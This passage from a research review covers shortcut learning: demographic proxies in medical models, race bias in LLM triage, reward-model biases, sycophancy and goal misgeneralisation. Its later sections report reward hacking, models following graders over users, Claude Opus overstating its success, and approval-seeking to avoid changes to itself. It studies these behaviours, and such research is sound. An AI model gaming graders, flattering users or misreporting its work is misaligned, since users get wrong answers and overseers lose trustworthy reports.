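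The second and third rows give the clearest evidence that encoding a feature is different from relying on it. Brown and colleagues selected networks from both sets that encoded age equally well, to within about nine years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of the patient's age in the networks trained on the balanced data, compared with 47% in those trained on the biased data. Measuring only how well the networks encoded age would not have revealed this difference.

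The acne result is harder to interpret. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, and the networks encoded age strongly and were much worse at recognising acne in older people. Changing how strongly they encoded age had no significant effect on this gap, so Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut didn't cause it. But the correlation for acne was 0.18, which isn't very different from the 0.22 that they counted as evidence of a shortcut in the first row, so the test is less clear for weak cases than for strong ones.

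Kim and colleagues also used MIMIC-CXR, and their results seem at first to contradict Yang and colleagues'. Their six networks encoded race well, distinguishing Black patients from White ones with an average AUC of 0.83. But subtracting the linear trace of race lowered the AUC for chest findings by only 0.0015. Race ranked 14th of 24 patient characteristics by the size of this drop, and heart failure ranked first. The best predictor of the drop's size was how closely a characteristic was associated with the finding in the hospital's records, which accounted for about half of the variation.

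The networks' AUC still differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, at least 30 times the drop from removing information about race. Removing information about heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), and age together lowered overall performance by 0.026 but did not narrow the gaps by sex or age. Kim and colleagues link the racial gap to differences in how common each finding was across groups.

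The two studies measured different things, so both results can be right. Yang and colleagues trained whole networks to detect disease, whereas Kim and colleagues added simple classifiers to existing networks. Yang and colleagues also counted errors at a fixed threshold. If a model lowers the scores of all young patients by the same amount, it will miss more of the sick ones, but the ranking among young patients, and therefore their AUC, won't change. The studies also agree about age, which was third on Kim and colleagues' list, so the evidence that X-ray models rely on age is stronger than the evidence for race. For race, the best evidence is Brown and colleagues' test with enlarged hearts, because they changed the encoding themselves.

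### Moving to another hospital

Yang and colleagues also tried to correct the unequal errors. Some of their training methods gave more weight to groups that were rare or that the network handled badly, and others penalised the network for encoding the attribute. On new patients from the same hospital, several of these methods nearly closed the gaps with little loss of overall accuracy. But the fairer models were worse in other ways. For example, the reliability of their probabilities for "no abnormality" varied more between groups.

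The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other sources in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness carried over less reliably. For detecting fluid around the lungs, the correlation between fairness across age groups in Boston and elsewhere was 0.98. For detecting a collapsed lung, the correlation for fairness across groups defined by both sex and race was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a weak positive one.

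Yang and colleagues trained a network on Stanford X-rays to recognise images with no abnormality. At Stanford, it wrongly classified sick men and sick women as healthy about equally often. When the same network was used on X-rays from a Boston hospital, this error became 0.8 percentage points more common for men and 3.9 points more common for women. Nobody could have measured this difference using only the Stanford X-rays.

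Across 42 tests, models chosen for encoding a patient attribute least were, on average, fairer on data from other sources than models chosen for having the smallest fairness gap on the data they were trained on. This suggests that the links between patient attributes and disease in Boston were part of what failed to carry over. The evidence for race is more limited, because only the Boston and Stanford datasets record it.

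Other attempts to reduce unfairness have had less success, even at the original hospital. The 2024 review describes a comparison of ten methods on nine medical datasets, in which none did significantly better than ordinary training. The problem persists in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a model trained on images and text, using X-rays from Spain with 48 kinds of finding. The model's rate of missed findings differed between men and women by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of the 48, and between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 by more than 20 points for 45 of them.

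### Pathology slides

*Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples* (Caruso, 2025) describes how a team at Harvard Medical School found that AI models can infer demographic information from tissue slides. Pathologists don't expect to learn a patient's race from such slides. The team tested four models on 20 types of cancer and found unequal accuracy by race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. For example, the models had trouble distinguishing subtypes of lung cancer in African American patients and in men, and subtypes of breast cancer in younger patients.

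The team proposed three causes. The training data contained fewer slides from some groups. Some cancers are also less common in some groups, and the models were sometimes worse for these groups even with a similar number of slides. Finally, the models may detect the effects of particular mutations and use them to identify the cancer type, which works less well in groups where those mutations are rarer.

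Only some of this involves a proxy. A shortage of slides from a group can lower accuracy for that group without one. Identifying a cancer by its mutations is closer to using a proxy, as when a model predicts BRAF mutations from microsatellite instability. The model would rely on the mutation, and patients' race would matter only because the mutation is more common in some groups.

The remedy developed by Kun-Hsing Yu's team, FAIR-Path, adds contrastive learning to the training. This rewards a model for giving different types of cancer different internal representations and for reducing the differences between demographic groups. FAIR-Path cut the disparities by about 88%, which fits Yu's view that the models had been relying on patterns specific to certain groups. The result doesn't prove his view, because FAIR-Path also trains the models to separate the cancers better, which could help the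 groups they had handled worst.

In another pathology study, race seems to have mattered little. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* (2026) examined a model that reads pathologists' written reports and predicts where in the body a cancer started. Few of the internal features it used also helped predict race. Removing those few changed its accuracy score by at most 1.1 percentage points for White, Black and Asian patients. The other groups were too small to measure the change precisely.

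### One word in an emergency case

The test is much easier with text, because a researcher can change a patient's stated race and leave every other word alone. Wang, Wang and Yang did this in *Disparity Laundering* (2026), using descriptions of 120 real emergency-department patients. They changed "a 47-year-old male" to "a 47-year-old Black male" in one version and "a 47-year-old White male" in another. Language models then rated how urgently each patient needed care on the Emergency Severity Index, a standard scale from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

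Each team consisted of five copies of a model. Each copy first answered alone, then saw some of the others' answers and revised its own over two rounds. A final step combined the answers into one decision. The researchers tested five models and four layouts, which differed in whose answers each copy could see.

Before any discussion, switching the patient's race from White to Black changed the rating in 6.2% to 10.6% of cases, depending on the model. Some of these changes were probably random, since the models don't always give the same answer twice. But random changes should favor each version about equally often, and these didn't. With Llama 3.3, for instance, the Black version got the more urgent rating 99 times and the White version 11 times.

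The difference remained after discussion. In all 20 combinations of model and layout, the final decisions were more urgent on average for the Black version. In one case, three of the five copies rated the Black patient a full level more urgent than the White one, and the other two then changed their answers to match.

The gaps were small, at most 0.069 of a level. The next table averages the researchers' figures over the 20 combinations. A gap of 0.044 is like moving about 4 more patients in every 100 up one level.

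| | Average gap between Black and White versions, in levels |
| --- | --- |
| Copies answering alone | 0.044 |
| Final decision | 0.044 |
| Final decision, last step told to ignore race | 0.045 |
| Final decision, last step given a description without race | 0.044 |
| Final decision, every copy warned about stereotypes | 0.071 |
| Every copy given a description without race | 0 |

Wang and colleagues stress that for every model, at least one layout widened the gap or left it unchanged. On average, though, discussion neither widened nor narrowed the gap. The differences between layouts may be mostly due to chance. When the copies of Mistral's model answered alone, before the layout could have any effect, their gap still ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four sets of runs.

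Removing race at the last step did nothing because it had already affected the copies' urgency ratings, which looked like ordinary clinical numbers. The last step received five ratings that were slightly higher for the Black patient, with nothing to show why. The copies' explanations would not have helped a doctor find the problem either. When the researchers had two of the models explain their answers, none of the 1,983 explanations for the differing decisions mentioned race.

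Comparing the models' accuracy for each race would also have missed the problem. The researchers had the hospital's urgency ratings for 60 of the patients, and each model's average error was about the same for both versions. The models often rated patients as less urgent than the hospital had, so a slightly more urgent rating was sometimes closer to the hospital's.

The researchers also gave each copy a different version of the same patient: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, or no stated race. When every copy could see all the others' answers, the gap between the copies that saw the Black and White versions was 67% to 94% smaller than usual. When each copy saw only the previous copy's answer, the gap remained or grew. Leaving race out is simpler and works at least as well here, but real records might still contain clues such as a patient's language or neighbourhood.

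This is the most direct evidence of reliance on race in any of these studies, since only the word changed. But the evidence is narrow, because the patients all came from one source and the models were open-weight ones from 2024 and 2025. Newer systems may behave differently. The direction of the effect may surprise readers who expect models to neglect Black patients. Wang and colleagues argue that it is still harmful, because when an emergency department moves one patient forward for no medical reason, another has to wait.

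### When race or sex is useful information

Using a patient's sex or skin colour can be appropriate in a medical model. Brown and colleagues point out that breast cancer is more common in women, melanoma in people with lighter skin, and keloid scars in people with darker skin. Without this information, a model could be less accurate.

Suppose that 10% of the women a clinic scans for a breast lump have cancer, but only 1% of the men do. A certain pattern on the scan is 20 times as likely with cancer as without it. If a woman's scan shows this pattern, her odds of having cancer are 20 × 1/9, which is a 69% chance. A man's odds are 20 × 1/99, which is a 17% chance. A model that gives the two patients different scores is using sex correctly. But at another clinic, doctors might send only men with obvious symptoms for a scan, so that 10% of the men scanned also have cancer. A man whose scan shows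 the pattern there also has a 69% chance of cancer, and a model that still gives 17% will miss cancers in men.

Brown and colleagues therefore count the use of an attribute as a shortcut only if it makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. They leave it to the people using the model to decide what is considerable. By this definition, race was a shortcut in their enlarged-heart networks, because some networks that encoded it less were fairer and just as accurate. Race was also a shortcut in the emergency cases, where leaving it out changed the average error by no more than 0.04 of a level.

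In DeGrave and colleagues' pictures, darker skin went with higher melanoma scores from the skin classifiers. People with darker skin get melanoma less often, so a classifier that used skin tone as evidence of risk should give them lower scores. Even if the classifiers were responding to skin tone and not to lighting, they were not using it in a medically justified way.

However, good overall performance can hide harm to unusual patients. Men are such a small share of people with breast cancer that a model could use sex to become more accurate overall while missing most cancers in men. Someone has to decide whether the added accuracy justifies those missed cancers, because the test can't be used to settle that.

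Race raises a further difficulty because its link with disease is often indirect. Yang and colleagues give the example of socioeconomic status, which affects health and differs between racial groups by amounts that vary across places and periods. They suggest that a model should rely on an attribute only as much as the attribute affects the disease, and that the people who deploy the model should decide whether race may stand in for causes like this. When the underlying cause is known, recording it directly can help show whether race is standing in for it. If race predicts a disease only because it is correlated with poverty, it should add little to the prediction once the model has good information about poverty.

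## When a proxy becomes what a system pursues

A skin classifier that relies on ink can't make ink appear, because its diagnosis has no effect on which picture comes next. Chatbots and game-playing programs are different, because their training scores the results of their own outputs. If a proxy feature goes with a high score, such a system can score higher by producing the feature or moving towards it. It then pursues the proxy, meaning that it acts in ways that bring the proxy about. As with "caring about" a feature, this implies nothing about whether the system has experiences.

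### How a chatbot learns to write longer answers

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers often estimate one from people's choices. They show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, usually a modified language model, to give each answer a number, with higher numbers for the answers people chose. In the usual set-up, called the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two rewards sets the predicted chance that people choose answer A over answer B:

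P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training minimises a logistic loss on the difference in reward between the chosen answer and the rejected one. The loss depends on which answer people chose but not on why, so the reward model can learn to reward any feature common among the chosen answers, such as length, a confident tone or agreement with the user.

Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher rewards, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the reward model relies on length, the chatbot gets higher rewards for longer answers.

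Suppose that people choose a correct answer over an equally long wrong one 73% of the time, and that between two equally correct answers, they choose the one that is 100 words longer 60% of the time. The natural logarithms of these odds are about 1.0 and 0.4, so a reward model that fits these choices adds about 1.0 to the score of a correct answer and about 0.4 for every 100 words.

| Answer | Correctness bonus | Length bonus | Reward |
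| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, 100 words | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Wrong, 400 words | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Right, 400 words | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Correctness adds much more to the reward than 100 extra words do, but less than 300 extra words do. The long wrong answer therefore gets a higher reward than the short right one.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses training that maximises such a reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal case, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × reward), where β measures how strongly training favours higher-reward answers. Suppose the starting model gives the short right answer to a hard question 80% of the time and the long wrong one 20%.

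| β | Long wrong answers |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (starting model) | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

A reward difference of only 0.2 is enough to turn a chatbot that is usually right into one that is nearly always wrong. On an easier question, the starting model might sometimes give a long right answer too, and training would favour that over both the short right answer and the long wrong one. So the length bonus does the most damage on questions where the chatbot can write long answers but only its short ones are ever right.

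### Biases in reward models

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured such biases by having a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more flattering, vaguer or fuller of jargon, changing mainly one of these features at a time. Four reward models scored the resulting pairs, three commercial language models judged them, and people chose between the two answers in 100 pairs for each feature.

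The models favoured the list 89.5% of the time and the longer answer 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. The amount of a feature had a slight negative correlation with human approval (−0.12 on average) but a clear positive correlation with a reward model's approval (+0.36).

The reward models' training data contained some of these preferences in weaker form. When only one answer in a training pair was a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. But people also liked lists in the controlled test, where the reward models' choices differed from theirs on only about 15% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the choices differed on more than 50% of pairs.

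Newer reward models have some of the same faults and at least one new fault. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested an older reward model and four recent ones. On school mathematics, the older model favoured long-winded answers. Several of the recent models had the opposite bias, and sometimes rewarded a short wrong answer more than a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

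All five models also penalised expressions of doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answers, the models' accuracy at picking them fell by 22.6% on average. A chatbot trained against such a reward model can score higher by sounding certain, whether or not it is right.

The researchers then took questions on which each reward model gave the right answer the highest reward, and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Among the recent models, the rate ranged from 24% to 58%, so this tendency isn't a fixed property of reward models.

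Biases in a reward model matter only if they change what a chatbot does. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against one of these recent reward models, with a penalty for every word or part of a word it wrote. Its answers became shorter, as the researchers intended, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Training without the penalty did not change its confidence or accuracy. Many different rewards fit the same human choices, and changing the reward for one feature can make another feature the easiest way to score well.

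### Goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unusually clear case that OpenAI found in its own products. After the company released GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers, and later models used it even more. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

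The company had trained its models with a reward for a playful, nerdy style. When staff compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", the answers with either word got a higher reward in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. No one had intended to reward these words, but metaphors about creatures tended to occur in playful writing.

The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy. Yet as goblins became more common in the nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without those instructions. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5, some of which earlier models had probably written. A habit rewarded in one setting could therefore enter the next model's training data. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins more than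 GPT-5.4 did.

### Sycophancy

A chatbot is sycophantic when it agrees with or flatters a user who needs correcting. Many researchers think reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) causes this because people reward agreement, and the evidence partly supports that explanation.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour answers that agree with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average reward. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

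These rewards need not reflect what raters do most of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward depends on the average log-odds, so strong preferences weigh heavily. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine comparisons, and 1% of the time in a tenth where agreement is dangerous. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, so the average is slightly negative and the reward favours correction.

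In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded the answers in three large collections of human choices to measure how strongly people favour agreement. HH-RLHF comes from paid crowd workers, Chatbot Arena from visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries.

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable |
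| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreeable answers is weak, and much of it occurs where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But when users made unjustified claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer won by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, though it lost by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. The results seem to depend a good deal on who chooses between the answers and what instructions they get.

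Having a language model choose between answers, instead of people, doesn't necessarily keep a reward model from favoring sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma made the choices according to a written set of principles that discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training to find out when sycophancy appears. The models first learned to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and finally, in preference training, to favour the answer marked as better in each of many pairs. On three tests of sycophancy, the models' scores after the imitation stage were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by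 an average of 4.2 points.

One of the models, OLMo 3, sided with users' stated opinions 71.6% of the time after learning to predict text, 79.6% after imitating examples and 81.8% after preference training. The largest of these increases came later, with the figure reaching 93.5% after a final stage that rewarded answers a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

These results don't contradict Shapira and colleagues' analysis. The three models learned directly from pairs of answers, without a separate reward model, and few of the pairs recorded people's choices. For most pairs, either another language model had rated the answers or the developers had paired a stronger model's answer with a weaker one's. The study can't show how much sycophancy human choices would have added, but it does suggest that much of a chatbot's agreeableness comes from imitating agreeable text.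 Agreeableness can also change without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

### The coin at the end of the level

A system can pursue a proxy even when its reward is unbiased. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. They trained a neural network to play by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and the ones that lead to reward become more likely. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin.

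In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the program, or agent, learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and jumped obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this error, and more randomisation reduced it further. Those levels act like the minority group in a classifier's training data, because they contain most of the reward that an agent misses by running to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in which agents trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

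A little variation in training isn't always enough to stop an agent from pursuing a proxy. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

Agents also learn proxies other than location. Researchers trained another maze agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned the colour. A third agent got points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, which made keys worth collecting. When the researchers reversed this ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last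 chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

### Goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent still acts capably in a new setting, but it gets a low reward because it appears to maximise something other than the reward it was trained on. An agent that froze or fell into a pit when the coin moved would instead have lost its capability.

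The agent stays competent because the training levels tested its skills far more thoroughly than its choice of destination. Layouts varied from level to level, so only an agent that could handle enemies and obstacles in general could score well. But the coin was always in the same position, so "go to the coin" and "go to the right" always earned the same reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states more generally that if the training environment is ambiguous between two substantially different goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

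Langosco and colleagues make "acts capably" precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. One is that the agent is trying to reach one of a list of goals, and the other is that it follows some fixed rule for moving, with no goal. A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if the first explanation makes the path more probable but the reward is low. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability above 99.9% that an agent heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and about 7% for an agent that got stuck when it started somewhere new.

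*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify what counts as a low reward. The calculation is also impractical for anything much bigger than a grid. A simpler check is to choose a likely proxy that training never used as a reward and measure how well the agent does at it. When *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applied this check, the agents that did badly at the intended task still did well at the proxy.

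Reward hacking is a different failure, in which the reward itself is wrong and the system gets a high reward by doing something its designers didn't want. The chatbot that writes long wrong answers is an example, since the reward model gives longer answers higher scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was exactly what the designers wanted, and the agent that ran past the coin didn't get the reward.

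The remedy depends on which failure it is. A better reward would stop the chatbot from writing padding. CoinRun's reward was already right, so moving the coin helped where correcting the reward could not have. The goblins involve both failures, because the reward for the nerdy style mistakenly rewarded them and they then spread to answers where nothing did.

### Language models that follow the grader

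Language models can fail the same way the CoinRun agent did. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The reward was right for every question, but the model learned to choose answers by their position.

A more worrying proxy is a grader's approval. Companies now train models on many tasks where a program or another model grades the result. As long as the grader is right, doing what the user wants and doing what the grader rewards require the same behavior, just as getting the coin and reaching the end of the level did.

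*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model follows the grader's preferences or those of users or developers. The researchers trained models further on made-up documents about what the grader rewards, written so that the grader's preferences conflicted with those of the users or developers. They then measured how often the models did what each side preferred.

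They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a stage of reinforcement learning for capabilities, which included no safety training. On coding and alignment tasks, the versions' answers often followed the grader's preferences, and did so more as training went on. As a check, the researchers also trained gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to exploit its rewards. Its average shift towards the grader's preferences was 33% before this training and 86% after.

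This is the strongest evidence here that training can make a language model pursue a proxy, because changing only the model's information about the grader changed its behaviour to match. But the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b also shifted by 33%, and some of that might come from the documents, since exposure to many documents about a behaviour may make a model more likely to produce it. The o3 versions were unfinished, so the results don't show how the released model behaved.

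### Whether a learned proxy is a goal

People often describe the CoinRun agent as wanting to get to the end of the level. Its behaviour also fits other descriptions, such as going to the wall where the coin used to be. To decide between these two, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. It kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

The network had two parts. One chose the moves, and the other, called the critic, estimated how much reward was coming and guided the first part's training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and didn't noticeably change when a coin was visible. So the two parts had learned different proxies. The agent ran straight past the place its critic rated highest, so it seems more likely that it had a habit of moving right than that it was trying to reach a particular place.

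It can also be unclear whether a language model is pursuing a proxy as a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model had to cross a grid that contained a useless key, and it picked up the key in 17% of runs. The paper suggests that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. No reward had ever trained the model to collect keys in this task, so it is hard to attribute the behaviour to a goal, even though a few runs on their own might suggest one.

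The same dispute has arisen over grader approval. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes: a tirade*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the tendency of Anthropic's Claude Opus to make its work look more successful than it is. According to the post, the model is easily led to acknowledge that its users dislike this, but getting it to stop is nearly impossible. If the model were trying to satisfy the user, or even to fool a careless judge, the acknowledgement should change its behaviour. The post therefore attributes the behaviour to "an overpowering urge". In the same discussion, one of the researchers behind the o3 experiment disagreed, citing that experiment as evidence that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants.

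Both could be right about different behaviours. If a model learns that a behaviour is no longer rewarded, a habit should persist, while a goal should lead the model to act differently. By that test, the made-up documents revealed something more like a goal, and Opus's presentation of its work looks more like a habit.

Looking inside a model can add to this evidence. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) propose that a goal should form before the action, be able to lead to different actions in different circumstances, and last until the action is finished. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model, lists of two to four small programming tasks and looked for a state with these properties among its attention heads, the parts of the network that bring in information from earlier text.

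The researchers found 122 heads whose combined output described the next task. Three tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model began that task, they could turn this output into a plain-language description that matched what the model went on to write more than 90% of the time. When they copied the output from a Python program into a C++ program, the model usually carried out the same task in C++. The model therefore encoded the task separately from the words used to carry it out.

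The third property was more complicated. A signal for the current task lasted while the model wrote the code, but the model didn't retain it and seems to have repeatedly worked the task out from the instructions and the code so far. When the researchers made a larger set of 250 heads read a different list of tasks, the model switched to a task from that list about 94% of the time. Sen Sharma and colleagues note that philosophers would disagree about whether this is a goal. It is one for those who require only that the goal's content is represented and causes the behaviour, but not for those who think an intention is a single state that a person keeps until it is fulfilled.

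The researchers had written these tasks into the instructions, so the experiment shows that a language model can represent an aim it has been given, but not that a proxy learned in training takes the same form. Models of this size also didn't reliably persist when something got in the way, though many people would expect a system with a goal to do so.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) comes closer to the case of a learned proxy. It reports that training on a reward with a loophole strengthens an internal sign of the proxy before the model visibly exploits the loophole, and that intervening on related directions in the model's activations reduces the exploitation. This is evidence that the exploitation has an identifiable cause inside the model, but a habit would also have such a cause, so it doesn't establish that the model pursues the proxy as a goal.

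Even a model that clearly pursues approval might do so for different reasons. On its alignment blog, OpenAI distinguishes a model that seeks the grader's approval as an end in itself from one that seeks it to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding changes to itself. The two would behave alike during training. Several recent models have reasoned in writing about what a grader would reward without being asked to, which is some evidence of reward-seeking, but a model can also act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down.

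## Finding and weakening a reliance nobody named

Researchers weaken a trained network's reliance on a bad proxy by changing what training rewards, retraining part of the network or changing the data. They can't delete a line to remove the proxy, as they could in a written program. Most of these methods work best when someone already knows the proxy and has marked which pictures contain it.

### Labelling every training picture

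In the Waterbirds benchmark, a group label gives both the kind of bird and the background. The simplest method that uses these labels is group reweighting, which draws training pictures from all four groups equally often. The 56 waterbirds on land then count for as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues found that group reweighting reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training with carefully tuned settings.

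Reweighting sets the weights by group size, but some small groups are easy to learn and don't need the extra weight. When the researchers tried it on natural-language inference, with words such as "never" as the proxy, worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% of ordinary training. Their own method, Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), adjusts the weights during training and reached 77.7%. Its objective is:

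min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and the sum covers the n_g training examples in group g. Training therefore tries to lower the average loss of whichever group has the highest one. Each step works like this:

1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small constant, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
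3. Update the network as usual, but scale the update by the group's weight.

If η is 0.01 and one group's loss stays at 2.0 while another's stays at 0.1, the first group will have about 6.7 times the second's weight after 100 updates to each.

Group DRO works only if a rule that depends on the proxy does badly in at least one group. That condition fails if the network memorises the minority examples, because the training loss is then close to zero in every group. With a standard penalty on large weights, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 76.9%. A penalty 10,000 times as strong raised it to 84.6%. With ordinary training, the stronger penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%, probably because a network that can't memorise the exceptions does best on average by following the proxy and misclassifying them.

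Small groups are also easier to memorise, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. With C = 2, the value that worked best, this added 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%, and to 91.4% with further tuning.

Ye and colleagues call it a strong assumption that group labels will be available for training. *Label Efficient Group Robustness via Out of Distribution Concept Curation* (Yang, 2024) suggests collecting example pictures of an unlabelled proxy from any source and labelling each training picture by its similarity to them, though someone still has to think of the proxy first. *Subgroups matter for robust bias mitigation* warns that the chosen groups may also fail to capture the real cause of a model's errors.

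### Labelling fewer pictures

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, need group labels only for a small separate set of pictures:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. From the separate set, take equally many pictures from each group.
3. Discard the network's last layer and train a new one on these pictures, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero.
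4. Repeat step 3 with ten random selections and average the resulting weights.

This assumes that the network already encodes the core feature and that its last layer gives the proxy too much weight. To check, the researchers trained a network on pictures in which every bird appeared against its matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had first trained on everyday photographs, which may have taught it much about birds. But Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues found, on several image and text tasks, that ordinary training encodes core features about as well as training designed to protect the worst group.

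The assumption doesn't always hold. On pictures that paired a digit with a car or truck, Kirichenko and colleagues could not recover the vehicle well when the digit always matched the label. On pictures where shape and texture conflicted, retraining the last layer raised the share of answers that followed shape from 21.4% to only 34.0%, compared with 81% for a network trained entirely on repainted photographs. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert report in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) that, on medical images, the method can help the worst group but leaves the network susceptible to proxies.

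Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, try to infer which training examples belong to the minority:

1. Train a network for a limited time.
2. List the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Train a second network on all the examples, with the listed ones repeated many times.

The method assumes that networks learn the proxy first, so that early mistakes are mostly examples where the proxy predicts the wrong label. On Waterbirds, the list of early mistakes contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. But judging by the published proportions, over half the list was waterbirds on water, where the background predicts the correct label. Liu and colleagues think the first network missed these because waterbirds are rare in the training data. Removing the waterbirds on water from the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of the method's benefit comes from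 correcting class imbalance.

The table compares the methods on Waterbirds. Every row except the last also used group labels to tune the settings.

| Method | Group labels used | Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training in the same study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group reweighting | Every training picture | 88.0% | 63.7% |
| Group DRO | Every training picture | 91.4% | 63.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | A small separate set | 92.9% | 74.9% |
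| Just Train Twice | For tuning only | 86.7% | 72.6% |
| Just Train Twice, tuned for average accuracy | None | 62.5% | — |

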